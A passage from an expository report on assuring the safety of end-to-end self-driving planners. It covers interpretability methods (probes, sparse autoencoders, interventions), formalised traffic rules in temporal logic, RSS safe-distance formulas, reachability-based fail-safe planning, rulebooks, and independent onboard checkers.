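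A similar shortcut affected tests of later planners. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that a model can do well on standard benchmarks using only the car's own state. Weng and colleagues found the same when they rebuilt AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's state and past trajectory but no images. On nuScenes recordings, its planned positions were on average 0.56 metres from the human driver's, against 0.83 metres for UniAD. Its calculated collision rate was also lower, at 0.20 per cent against 0.40 per cent. Cars mostly go straight, and their current speed is a good guide to where they will be over the next three seconds.

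They then selected the 686 frames in which the car had to turn or change lanes. AD-MLP was still slightly closer to the human trajectory than UniAD, but its collision rate rose to 0.94 per cent, about six times UniAD's 0.15. The average distance from the human trajectory had failed to distinguish a planner that sees the road from one that does not. Later benchmarks therefore put more weight on closed-loop driving and difficult scenes.

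Driving models still rely on shortcuts despite harder tests. When Jeon and colleagues deleted all the other vehicles from simulated scenes, their imitation and trial-and-error models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although an empty road should be easier. The models seem to have relied partly on other traffic, perhaps to tell where the road goes. The effect shrank with more training data.

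### Auxiliary outputs

Engineers can score a network's auxiliary outputs against labelled data, which is simpler than interpreting its activations. PARA-Drive, for example, produces a map and bounding boxes alongside its planned trajectory. But its planner doesn't receive these outputs, so replacing them with nonsense would not change the trajectory.

Training on readable tasks other than occupancy prediction also improves the planner. When Weng and colleagues left out motion prediction, planned departures from the road rose from 0.32 to 4.05 per cent. Leaving out mapping barely affected collisions but raised departures from the correct lane from 1.20 to 3.03 per cent. A developer can therefore argue that training with these tasks is likely to improve driving, but not that a correct map in a particular scene means the plan is correct.

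Some planners choose a trajectory using outputs that people can read. GTRS gives each candidate trajectory separate scores for collisions, progress, traffic lights and staying on the road, then uses the scores to choose one. An engineer who wonders why the car did not brake can look up the scores of a braking trajectory. But according to Motzkus and Bernhard, GTRS also gives the maximum score for traffic-light compliance when there is no traffic light. At a red light, a maximum score could therefore mean either that the car will stop or that the network has not detected the light. They suggest training future networks to detect violations instead, so that a high score means the network has found one.

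### Concept bottlenecks

In a network with a concept bottleneck, the first part turns the image into named quantities, such as the distance to the cyclist and her speed, and the second part, the planner, receives only those quantities. A tester can change the distance and see how the planner responds, much as with a modular stack. DeepDriving, an early example, predicted quantities relevant to driving instead of control commands, according to Guan and colleagues' history of end-to-end driving.

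The disadvantage is that the named quantities have to contain everything the planner needs. Weng and colleagues measured something close to this disadvantage by removing the planner's access to the feature map and giving it one other kind of information at a time. Every version of the planner also received the navigation command. The collision rates come from recordings.

| Information given to the planner | Collisions (per cent) | Average distance from the human trajectory (metres) |
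|---|---|---|
| Navigation command only | 5.88 | 4.66 |
| Occupancy output | 1.85 | 3.26 |
| Map output | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| Boxes from motion prediction | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Learned queries from motion prediction | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Feature map and learned queries | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The planner with boxes had about seven times as many collisions as the planner with the corresponding queries. This overstates the harm from a real bottleneck, which would provide boxes, map and occupancy together. Still, the queries clearly contained useful information that the boxes lacked.

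A bottleneck can also leak if developers train both parts together, because the first part may learn to encode extra information in the exact value of a named quantity. A cyclist probability of 0.31 might then affect the planner differently from 0.32 because the last digit carries information about the shadow under the van. Training the two parts separately, or rounding the values, makes this harder, but either may reduce performance. If the bottleneck doesn't leak, developers can claim that the planner's decision depends only on values that people can inspect, test and change, though they must still show that those values are correct.

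### Sparse autoencoders

Developers have to choose the concepts for a probe or a bottleneck in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead searches the activations for patterns that researchers can name afterwards. This helps because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. The method approximates a vector of activations x as

x ≈ D z

where the columns of D are learned patterns, called features, and z gives the strength of each one. Training minimises ‖x − D z‖² but allows only a few entries of z to differ from zero. Researchers then look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and try to name it.

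Motzkus and Bernhard inserted autoencoders into GTRS and another planner, iPAD, just before the part that scores the trajectories. For GTRS they chose 256 features, with at most 64 active for any one trajectory. Several features responded to a car ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow markings at left turns. In one scene this feature was strongly active although the self-driving car went straight, and it counted against the straight trajectory. The most active features in that scene were often not the ones that most influenced the chosen trajectory.

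They also found that one "car ahead" feature affected the score for traffic-light compliance, presumably because cars often stop close behind one another at red lights. It would be dangerous for the planner to rely on this feature when it is first to arrive at a light, with no car ahead. The benchmark gives little reason to think the planner often did so, since the chosen trajectories scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance. But testers now know to try that scene, which they could not have learned from the overall score.

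Some features have no clear meaning, and Motzkus and Bernhard do not consider a complete dictionary of features feasible. The autoencoder also changes the planner it is meant to explain. The chosen version lowered the overall driving score on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded scenes, from 0.524 to 0.497, although the activations it reconstructed were almost identical to the originals. A version with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552. Even small reconstruction errors can change which trajectory the planner selects, so an explanation of the modified planner may not hold for the original.

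### Interventions on internal activations

To find out whether the planner uses a piece of information, researchers can change it and run the rest of the network again. If z contains the feature strengths and f is an output, the effect of feature i is

Iᵢ = average of | f(z) − f(z with zᵢ replaced by its usual value) |

In the earlier example, changing v would alter the deceleration by 5 m/s², but changing c would not alter it at all, showing that the deceleration does not depend on the cyclist.

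Jeon and colleagues applied the idea to predictions about other vehicles. They took the weights of a probe for one future position, scaled them by a chosen strength, and added them to the activations that represented another vehicle. This should make the network treat that vehicle as heading there. In some scenes they moved the vehicle's predicted position into the self-driving car's planned path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. They then used a second probe to read the self-driving car's own plan from a later layer.

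The plan changed in a little over 60 per cent of cases for each model: 36 of 59 for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART. Predictions about other vehicles therefore affect the plan, at least in many scenes. But the researchers read the new plan with a probe and did not drive it in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show that the car would have avoided a collision. It would also help to know how often a random change of the same size alters the plan.

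The other 40 per cent are hard to interpret. The planner may have ignored the vehicle, or the edit may have failed to move the vehicle in the representation the planner uses. Networks often store the same thing more than once. If either of two copies of c is enough to make the planner brake, deleting one has no effect, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the planner ignores cyclists. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that GTRS's "car ahead" features are partly redundant in this way. Large edits can also produce activations that no real scene would cause, and the network's response to those is weak evidence of how it would behave on the road.

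Interventions can also change how a planner drives without retraining. Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero that influenced many of GTRS's scores, one of them mostly for the worse:

| Measure (higher is better) | With autoencoder | With three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
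| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited planner left the drivable area less often but made less progress, so it had become more cautious. It also scored higher than the original planner without an autoencoder, which scored 0.524. Part of that gain may have little to do with understanding the features, since the planner with the larger autoencoder scored 0.552 with no features removed. A fair test would compare the edit with removing three random features, on scenes that weren't used to choose which features to edit.

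### Explanations in language

Some driving models can describe the scene or give reasons for their actions in words that anyone can read, including a passenger or a judge. But a network can learn to write a plausible reason without using that reason to drive, just as people can sincerely explain a decision while leaving out what influenced it.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, writes out its reasoning before it generates a trajectory. NVIDIA trained it on scenes labelled with the causes of the driver's decisions, and rewarded it when its reasoning and trajectory agreed. This should prevent obvious contradictions, such as a written plan to yield followed by a trajectory that accelerates. But the two can agree without the trajectory depending on the written reasoning. For example, a braking car ahead could cause both, even if the text mentions only a cyclist. To test for dependence,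 engineers could delete the cyclist from the written reasoning and see whether the trajectory changes, then delete the cyclist from the image and see whether both the reasoning and the trajectory change.

A model can also produce an explanation without relying on the image. The benchmark DriveBench (2025) gave vision-language models driving questions with damaged images or none at all. The models often still produced plausible answers, apparently from general knowledge and cues in the questions. A tester who judged those answers by how sensible they sounded would have wrongly concluded that the models had seen things they weren't shown.

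The blinker experiment by Theodoridis and colleagues shows the reverse case, in which a model encodes the right answer but gives the wrong one. They also added the probe's direction for "right blinker" to another model's activations, and that model then described a truck's right blinker as lit instead of its left, although the image was the same. The same kind of edit did not work for which way a pedestrian or bicycle was moving. The models, including the one tuned for driving, encoded a pedestrian's direction of movement poorly. That would be a serious gap in a planner that has to predict whether someone will step into the road, although video gives more information about movement than the single images in this test.

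Guan and colleagues list the connection between language and action as an open problem in end-to-end driving. Until developers can demonstrate that connection, a written explanation shows only that the network produced that text in that scene. This also applies to the explanations that Wayve's Alex Kendall has suggested regulators could ask for.

### Debugging

Interpretability methods are already useful for debugging, because an engineer can test any possible cause she finds with a probe or feature. She loses some time if it is wrong, but may avoid weeks of collecting data and retraining if it is right.

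Motzkus and Bernhard found, for example, that removing iPAD's rear camera did not change the autoencoder's features and had no measurable effect on the planner's prediction. A developer who had assumed that the planner checked behind the car before changing lanes would want to know this, and might never learn it from ordinary driving scores. The developer can then test the planner in a scene where a fast vehicle approaches from behind. The link between cars ahead and traffic lights suggests an equally simple test. In both cases the interpretability method helps the developer choose the scene, and the planner's behavior in that scene provides the evidence for or against the fault.

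### Accident investigation

After a crash, investigators could replay the recorded sensor data through the network and use a probe to estimate when it first encoded the cyclist. They would need the exact version of the software and enough of the sensor data to reproduce the network's state. Their answer would be less certain than the one the NTSB gave for Tempe, because the NTSB could rely on Uber's logs, which contained the labels and predicted paths that the software had used. Two experts who trained different probes, or chose different thresholds, could disagree about when the network detected the cyclist.

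Interventions come closer to what investigators need. They could insert the cyclist's representation a second earlier and check whether the planner brakes. If it does, the network probably encoded her too late or too weakly. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, as it was for the unsuccessful edits in the experiment by Jeon and colleagues. It is safer to edit the sensor data as well, for instance by moving the van so that the cyclist is visible sooner, because this tests the whole network without assuming how it represents her.

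A planner like GTRS gives investigators more evidence because it also scores the trajectories it rejects. Motzkus and Bernhard found that the "car ahead" features influenced GTRS's collision scores much more for trajectories likely to hit the car in front than for the ones it chose. An investigator could check whether the features for the cyclist had a similar influence on the collision score of the trajectory that hit her. If they had no effect, this would be good evidence about where the computation failed, though only in that one case.

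### Proof of safety

A safety case needs claims about scenes that nobody has tested. Knowing that the planner used the cyclist's position in one recording helps an investigator, but the developer has to argue that the planner will use it whenever it matters. Interventions can support that argument only by sampling, so they need as many examples as any other direct test of a failure rate. With 95 per cent confidence, 3,000 independent and representative interventions without a failure would support a rate below one in 1,000, and a rate below one in a million would take three million. Each test needs a valid edit as well as a suitable scene, so it may take more work than checking whether the car brakes.

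When developers retrain the network, the direction that encoded a cyclist may come to encode something else, so they have to refit the probes and autoencoders and repeat the interventions. They would also have to show that the new probe measures the same thing as the old one.

The same methods are much better at disproving a safety claim than at proving one. If a developer argues that the car is safe because its perception outputs are accurate, a single intervention that changes those outputs without changing the plan refutes the argument. To make the argument work, the developer would have to build the system so that its driving depends on those outputs, either with a bottleneck that the planner cannot bypass or with a separate check that uses the outputs to test the trajectory.

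## Can a planned trajectory be proved to obey traffic rules?

Software can check whether a planned trajectory obeys a traffic rule without knowing how the planner produced it, so the same check works for a modular planner, UniAD, or a single network that outputs waypoints. But legislators wrote traffic law for drivers and courts, so someone first has to translate each rule into a formula that a trajectory either satisfies or violates.

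### From a law to a formula

Under German law, drivers must "generally" keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this and other motorway rules into formulas in four steps. They first collected statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice on each rule. They then rewrote the rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it. Next they defined its terms as predicates, statements about the scene that are true or false at any given moment. Finally, they combined the predicates into a formula.

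Their precise version of the distance rule requires the self-driving car to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has three seconds to restore the distance. With shortened names for the predicates, the formula is

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⟹ safe_distance )

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⟹ mean "and", "not" and "if … then". The letters come from metric temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". A cut-in starts when cut_in is true now but was false at the previous moment, so the part with O exempts the car for three seconds after a cut-in starts.

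Suppose the safe distance is 7 metres and a van cuts in 5 metres ahead. The formula stays true for three seconds although the gap is too short. If the gap is still only 6 metres after that, the formula becomes false, and software can report exactly when. During the three seconds, the formula sets no limit on the gap, so the car could speed up towards the van without breaking this rule. A separate rule would have to forbid that.

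The choice of logic matters because many traffic rules contain durations. Several earlier projects used linear temporal logic, a simpler language, but *TR2MTL* (2024) considers it unsuitable for such rules. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), signal temporal logic can express durations and also measure how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. For a car that needs a gap of 7 metres and keeps 9, the result would be a margin of 2 metres instead of just "true".

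Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from drone recordings of German motorways. Of these vehicles, 63 per cent obeyed the distance rule, 78 per cent kept to the speed limits, and 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but the recordings contained no situations in which drivers might have broken them, so these results show only that the formulas raised no false alarms.

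Intersections need more rules and more assumptions. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, gives formulas for stop signs, traffic lights, priority and left turns. Under the stop-sign formula, a car may cross the line only if it has stopped less than a metre before it and stood still there for three seconds. About 90 per cent of the recorded vehicles complied, but most never passed a stop sign and counted as compliant anyway, so the rate was lower among those that did pass one. Some drivers rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it. The formulas assume an unobstructed view of the intersection and don't yet cover pedestrians or cyclists.

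### Calculating a safe distance

The distance rule still needs a number for "safe". Mobileye has proposed one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, designed so that they could prove a driving policy safe. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

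d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time of the rear car. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and afterwards it brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at B or less.

The formula describes the worst case within these limits. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes as gently as the rules allow. If the front car can brake harder than the rear car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so comparing the two stopping distances is enough.

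For example, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 ≈ 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5² / 8 ≈ 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

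| Change to the example | Safe distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 |
| Response time of 1 s | 62.6 |
| No acceleration during the response time | 35.0 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 23.9 |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² or more | 62.4 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 48.2 |
| Front car travels at 18 m/s | 47.9 |
| Front car is stationary | 68.2 |
| Both cars travel at 30 m/s | 83.2 |

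The motorway study used the same formula with *a* set to zero, but Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the self-driving car and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead. At 20 m/s this gives a safe distance of 7 metres, about a sixth of the distance in the RSS example. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but 7 metres would be unsafe on a wet road where the self-driving car can't brake at 10 m/s², and a 43-metre gap in dense traffic would encourage other drivers to cut in.

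The proof extends from a single moment to a whole journey by requiring a "proper response", which means the car must brake as the formula assumes whenever the gap falls below the safe distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane, where both drivers share the responsibility to brake. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that no collisions occur if everyone on the road follows the rules.

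Real drivers don't all follow the rules, so the guarantee for a single car is weaker. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), RSS aims to ensure that the car does not cause an accident, not that it is never in one. A car waiting at a red light can satisfy every RSS rule and still be hit from behind. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff also point out that the RSS rules do not come from any national law, so proving that a car complied with RSS does not prove that it obeyed German law.

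### Checking every position that others could reach

A following distance covers only the vehicle ahead. To check a turn or a lane change, software can use set-based reachability analysis. It computes, for each other road user i, the set Rᵢ(t) of all positions that the road user could occupy at time t. If E(t) is the space that the self-driving car would occupy, the trajectory passes when

E(t) ∩ Rᵢ(t) = ∅ for every road user i and every time t

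The car must never enter a place where anyone else could be at that time. This check covers every path that others could take under the assumptions, however unlikely, whereas an ordinary predictor chooses a few likely ones.

Suppose the rear bumper of a car ahead is 30 metres away, give or take 0.5 metres, and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, give or take 0.5 m/s. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second, its bumper could be anywhere between 35 and 42.5 metres from where the self-driving car started. After two seconds, the range is about 35 to 57.5 metres. The uncertainty has grown from one metre to about 22, and after a few more seconds the possible positions of several cars may cover the whole road. The software can limit this growth by leaving out positions that a driver could reach only by breaking traffic law.

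*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020), a doctoral thesis written with BMW's support, combined these sets with emergency plans. Pek aimed for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users behave legally. In each planning cycle, his software finds the last moment at which the car could still safely leave the planner's intended trajectory. From there it computes a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the predicted sets and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill outside the intersection.

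The argument extends to the whole journey by induction. The car starts with a verified fail-safe trajectory. It accepts a new plan only if that plan also leaves it with a fail-safe trajectory, and otherwise it follows the one it already has. The software therefore has to prove only that a fail-safe trajectory remains available, not that the planner's entire plan is safe.

Pek's team carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, using static obstacles, simulated vehicles and a foam pedestrian whose movements they simulated. In one pair of tests, a simulated vehicle cut in from the left and braked hard. When the self-driving car could use only the two left lanes, it had to brake. When it could also use the hard shoulder, it swerved there. In another test, the pedestrian walked across the lane at 1.5 m/s while the car was travelling at about 12 m/s. Pek had timed the pedestrian's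 entry so that the car would have to swerve, and it moved into the next lane with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the experiments.

For some of the tests he used a planner that produced random trajectories, which is a good way to show that the method does not depend on the planner's quality. But the experiments are weak statistical evidence of safety. Even 127 independent, randomly chosen encounters without a failure would only rule out failure rates above 2.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The case for safety depends on the proof, and the experiments show that the software can run fast enough and that a real car can follow the emergency trajectories.

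Testing the system on the road with several other road users was too dangerous, so Pek recorded three situations in Munich and applied the software to the recordings. The situations were a left turn at an intersection, a lane change in dense traffic, and pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't. In the left turn, the car had to give way to oncoming vehicles and a cyclist. From 2.4 seconds into the scene, the software could not rule out a collision on the planned path, and the fail-safe trajectory would have stopped the car at the intersection. At 5.4 seconds, after the cyclist had passed, the software approved the turn ahead of the oncoming traffic.

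In that scene, an oncoming vehicle could have turned right into the same road, close behind the self-driving car. The software excluded this possibility because it assumed the other driver would obey the safe-distance rule, so the proof doesn't cover a driver who breaks it. Including the possibility would have made the predicted set larger, and the software might have rejected the self-driving car's turn.

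The Tempe crash is a more serious reason to be cautious about assuming that people obey the law. A set that included walking across the road would have contained the woman's true path, whatever label Uber's software gave her. But if developers limit the set for each label to what the law allows, a "bicycle" label could again exclude the path of someone pushing a bicycle across the road. Developers have to decide which illegal behaviour to include, and each addition makes the car more cautious.

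### Road users that the car can't see

A set-based check can also cover hidden road users. For example, the software assumes that a cyclist might be behind a van, even if no sensor has detected one, and computes where that cyclist could go. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the resulting tradeoff between comfort and caution. If the emergency plan may only brake gently, the car needs more road to stop, so the software has to check further ahead and will reject more plans.

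Suppose a cyclist could emerge and stop 15 metres ahead of the car, and the car takes half a second to respond. The car can't approach the van at more than about 25 km/h if its emergency plan brakes at 2 m/s². The limit rises to about 33 km/h at 4 m/s², the compromise in that study, and to about 41 km/h at 7 m/s². If the cyclist could emerge only 5 metres ahead, the limit at 4 m/s² would be less than 17 km/h. Applying this rule to every parked van would annoy the drivers behind the car, though many of them would probably want it applied outside a school.

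### Vague rules

A formula must set exact limits where the law leaves them open. The word "generally" in the German distance rule allows exceptions, such as when traffic starts moving after a stop. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a method that handles this with two formulas, one strict and one lenient. Any trajectory that satisfies the strict formula clearly obeys the law, and any that fails the lenient one clearly breaks it. A partial version of the lenient formula applies only when the vehicles are not in a convoy and are travelling faster than 10 m/s. Trajectories that satisfy only the lenient formula require judgement, and a developer can program the planner to avoid them.

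Other terms need thresholds. For instance, drivers turning left must not "endanger" oncoming traffic. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff count a car as endangering another if it makes the other brake at 1 m/s² or more, or if it is in the shared part of the intersection less than one second before the other arrives. The car must also wait half a second after the other has left. These values are reasonable, but a court could choose different ones. A proof can show that the trajectory satisfies the formula, but only lawyers, courts or regulators can establish that the formula matches the law.

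Translation is also slow. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, nobody had published a comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules as of 2020. *TR2MTL* uses large language models to translate rules into metric temporal logic, which should save work. But a mistranslated rule is dangerous because every later proof that uses it will be valid but show compliance with the wrong rule. Someone who understands both the law and the logic still has to check each formula.

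### Breaking a rule for a good reason

Sometimes no available trajectory obeys every rule. If the van has broken down beside a solid centre line, the car must cross the line or wait behind the van indefinitely. A check that requires full compliance would reject every trajectory that passes the van. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules instead. Their employer, the self-driving company nuTonomy, used rulebooks to specify how its cars should behave.

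In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends above it. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to their bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. The rules have an order of priority, which may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

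One of their examples fits the van. The car can choose between four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose avoiding a blockage has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle are not ranked against each other. Then b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d, but b and c are not comparable, so the planner may choose either. If a regulator ranks staying in the lane above keeping clear of the obstacle, b is best, and the car passes close to the van in its own lane. With the opposite ranking, c is best, and the car crosses the line to leave more room. A cyclist behind the van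 would be a good reason to prefer c.

Censi and colleagues prove that developers can add priorities, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore fix the most important rules and let each company add the rest. Censi and colleagues suggest that countries should ideally set the priorities through public debate.

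Another of their examples shows why such a debate is needed. A car can either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. But under a strict ranking, the car follows the higher rule no matter how severely it breaks the lower ones. It would accept a fatal collision that was someone else's fault to avoid a minor one that was its own, unless a rule about injuries ranked higher still.

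Rulebooks also make proofs harder. Software can show that a trajectory obeys all the rules by examining only that trajectory. But to show that a violation was necessary, it has to search the alternatives, including any the planner may have missed, and show that none was better.

### The scene description

All these methods take the positions and speeds of other road users as given. If the detector misses the cyclist, the software computes no set of positions for her, and a trajectory that hits her will pass the check. The software can allow for measurement errors by making the sets larger, as in the example with the car ahead, but this does not account for a road user it has not detected. The proof also assumes that the controller follows the trajectory and that the brakes and tyres perform as the parameters require.

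This limits how independent the method is of the architecture. A modular stack already produces an object list, but if the planner and the check both use it, neither will account for a cyclist missing from it. UniAD and PARA-Drive can supply their readable outputs, and the check works even if the planner didn't use them, because it tests the trajectory directly. A single network without such outputs needs a separate perception system before anyone can check its trajectories for collisions, either in logs afterwards or onboard while the car drives. Its developer then has to label data and test detections, which is much of the work that end-to-end training was meant to avoid.

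### Proofs about the network itself

Checking trajectories one at a time doesn't show that the planner's next one will be safe. A proof about the network that covers a range of inputs would be stronger. The usual method computes bounds on the output from bounds on the input, layer by layer.

A toy network with two neurons shows how this works and why it is difficult. Let x be the input, and let the network compute

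h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂

where y is the braking command. For every x between 1 and 3, the answer is exactly y = 1. But a tester who bounds each neuron separately finds that h₁ lies between 1 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so y could be anywhere between −1 and 3. This range is valid but too wide to prove that the car brakes at all. An exact method considers separately the cases where each neuron is on or off, and gets the right answer. With n undecided neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, however, and 300 neurons would give about 10⁹⁰.

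*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) reports that researchers had used exact and approximate bounds to verify simple neural network controllers against sets of linear constraints. It also says that neural network collision avoidance was being tested for aircraft, but that its performance on road vehicles had not yet been shown. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the safety verification of deep neural networks as little studied. One method it covers searches the region around an input for changes that would make a classifier give the wrong answer.

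For a driving network f with camera image x, such a local property might be

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ c whenever no pixel changes by more than ε

If this holds, small changes in brightness can't cause a large change in steering, but the original steering could still be wrong. A network that ignores cyclists could satisfy the formula for every image, because it would still ignore them after the pixels changed.

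The specification is therefore a harder problem than the computing time. A learned planner that receives a list of objects has inputs with known meanings, so a tester can write "if the car ahead is stationary and less than 68 metres away, brake" and try to prove it for all speeds within a range. If the inputs were camera images, the tester would need a formula for every image that contains a stationary car. A modular interface clearly makes verification easier in this respect, even when the planner is a neural network. UniAD's planner, which works on queries, lacks this advantage.

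Recent work has mostly avoided the problem by checking a learned system's proposals. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions, then tests them with reachability analysis and formalised rules, including the German distance rule. It keeps the rules out of the model's prompt because the model might interpret them ambiguously. In 2026, Guan and colleagues still listed assuring safety while the system runs as an open challenge. There appears to be no published proof that a full-size network that turns camera images into a trajectory obeys even the safe-distance rule throughout its operational design domain.

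## Does an independent onboard checker make the planner's design matter less?

If an onboard checker caught every dangerous plan and the car always had a safe alternative, developers would not have to show that the planner itself was safe. The planner could then be either a modular stack or a single network.

Suppose the car is approaching the van that hides the cyclist. The planner proposes a trajectory past the van at 40 km/h. The checker, usually much simpler than the planner, compares this trajectory with the positions of other road users and fixed limits, such as a safe distance. If the trajectory passes, the controller follows it; otherwise, the car switches to a fallback, such as a braking trajectory that the checker has already approved. This cycle repeats several times a second.

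The idea of an independent checker goes back to the Simplex architecture, an early design for safety-critical systems. *Savvy* (2024) describes it as a complex, high-performance system running in parallel with a high-assurance system. The complex system is in control as long as it does not violate safety. Otherwise, decision logic switches control to the high-assurance system. This logic is hard to build because it has to trade off safety against performance. Switching too early leaves much of the driving to the high-assurance system, but switching too late leaves that system unable to avoid a collision.

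### The safety claim

For one encounter with a cyclist, let U be the event that the planner proposes an unsafe trajectory, A that the checker accepts the proposal, R that it rejects it, and F that the fallback causes harm. If safe trajectories cause no harm, then

P(harm) ≤ P(U) · P(A | U) + P(R) · P(F | R)

In the ideal Simplex design, the checker never accepts an unsafe trajectory and the fallback always works, so both terms are zero however bad the planner is. Pek's fail-safe trajectories come close to this ideal if the scene description is correct and other road users behave as assumed.

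The planner still matters if the checker is imperfect. Suppose the planner makes an unsafe proposal in one encounter in 1,000, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those proposals. The checker also rejects a safe trajectory in one encounter in 1,000, and the fallback causes harm in one of 10,000 rejections. The bound is then 1.2 harmful encounters per million. A planner with ten times as many unsafe proposals raises the bound to 11.1 per million. The checker makes both planners much safer, but the bound for the worse one is still about nine times as high.

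### What the companies have built

BMW uses a checker in its Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A "comfort channel" that combines all the sensors does the ordinary driving. Separate safety checks use the individual sensor channels, and the car switches to a fallback trajectory if it violates at least two of their limits. In a simplified version with one channel each for camera, radar and lidar, Werling and colleagues say "no safety-critical load" rests on the comfort channel. If that is right, BMW could replace the comfort channel's planner with an end-to-end network and keep most of its safety argument.

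Mobileye has a primary system that proposes a trajectory, a guardian that judges whether the proposal is valid, and a fallback that can produce its own trajectory. The car follows the primary's trajectory if the guardian approves it, and the fallback's otherwise. Mobileye presents this as a generalisation of majority voting. A majority of three sensors can settle whether to brake, but majority voting can't settle where the lane is if three systems each put it in a different place.

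Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state a theorem about this scheme. If each system fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined failure rate is on the order of ε². The car gets a wrong answer only if at least two of the three systems fail, so when each fails with probability ε, the combined rate is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

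For ε = 0.001, this is about three in a million, the same as for a majority vote. The theorem doesn't depend on how any of the systems works internally. According to the slides, Mobileye's own network has an extra output for direct control commands, which the company considers "fine" as a redundant component that may fail fairly often.

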